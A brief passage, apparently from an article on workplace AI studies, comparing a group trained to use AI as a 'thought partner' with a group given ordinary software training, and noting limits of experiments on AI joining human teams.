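The afternoon group then had training that presented AI as a "thought partner" to question and work with, while the morning group had ordinary software training. In a writing task, 77% of the afternoon group's documents and 62% of the morning group's received full marks. But average scores didn't differ significantly, and more than half of the afternoon group submitted nothing. People also did the task alone, so it can't show whether the training would improve coordination.

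Practising the task more might also help, since highly skilled teams in the Super Mario experiment did slightly better after an AI joined. None of these experiments tested this by giving some teams extra practice before the AI joined.
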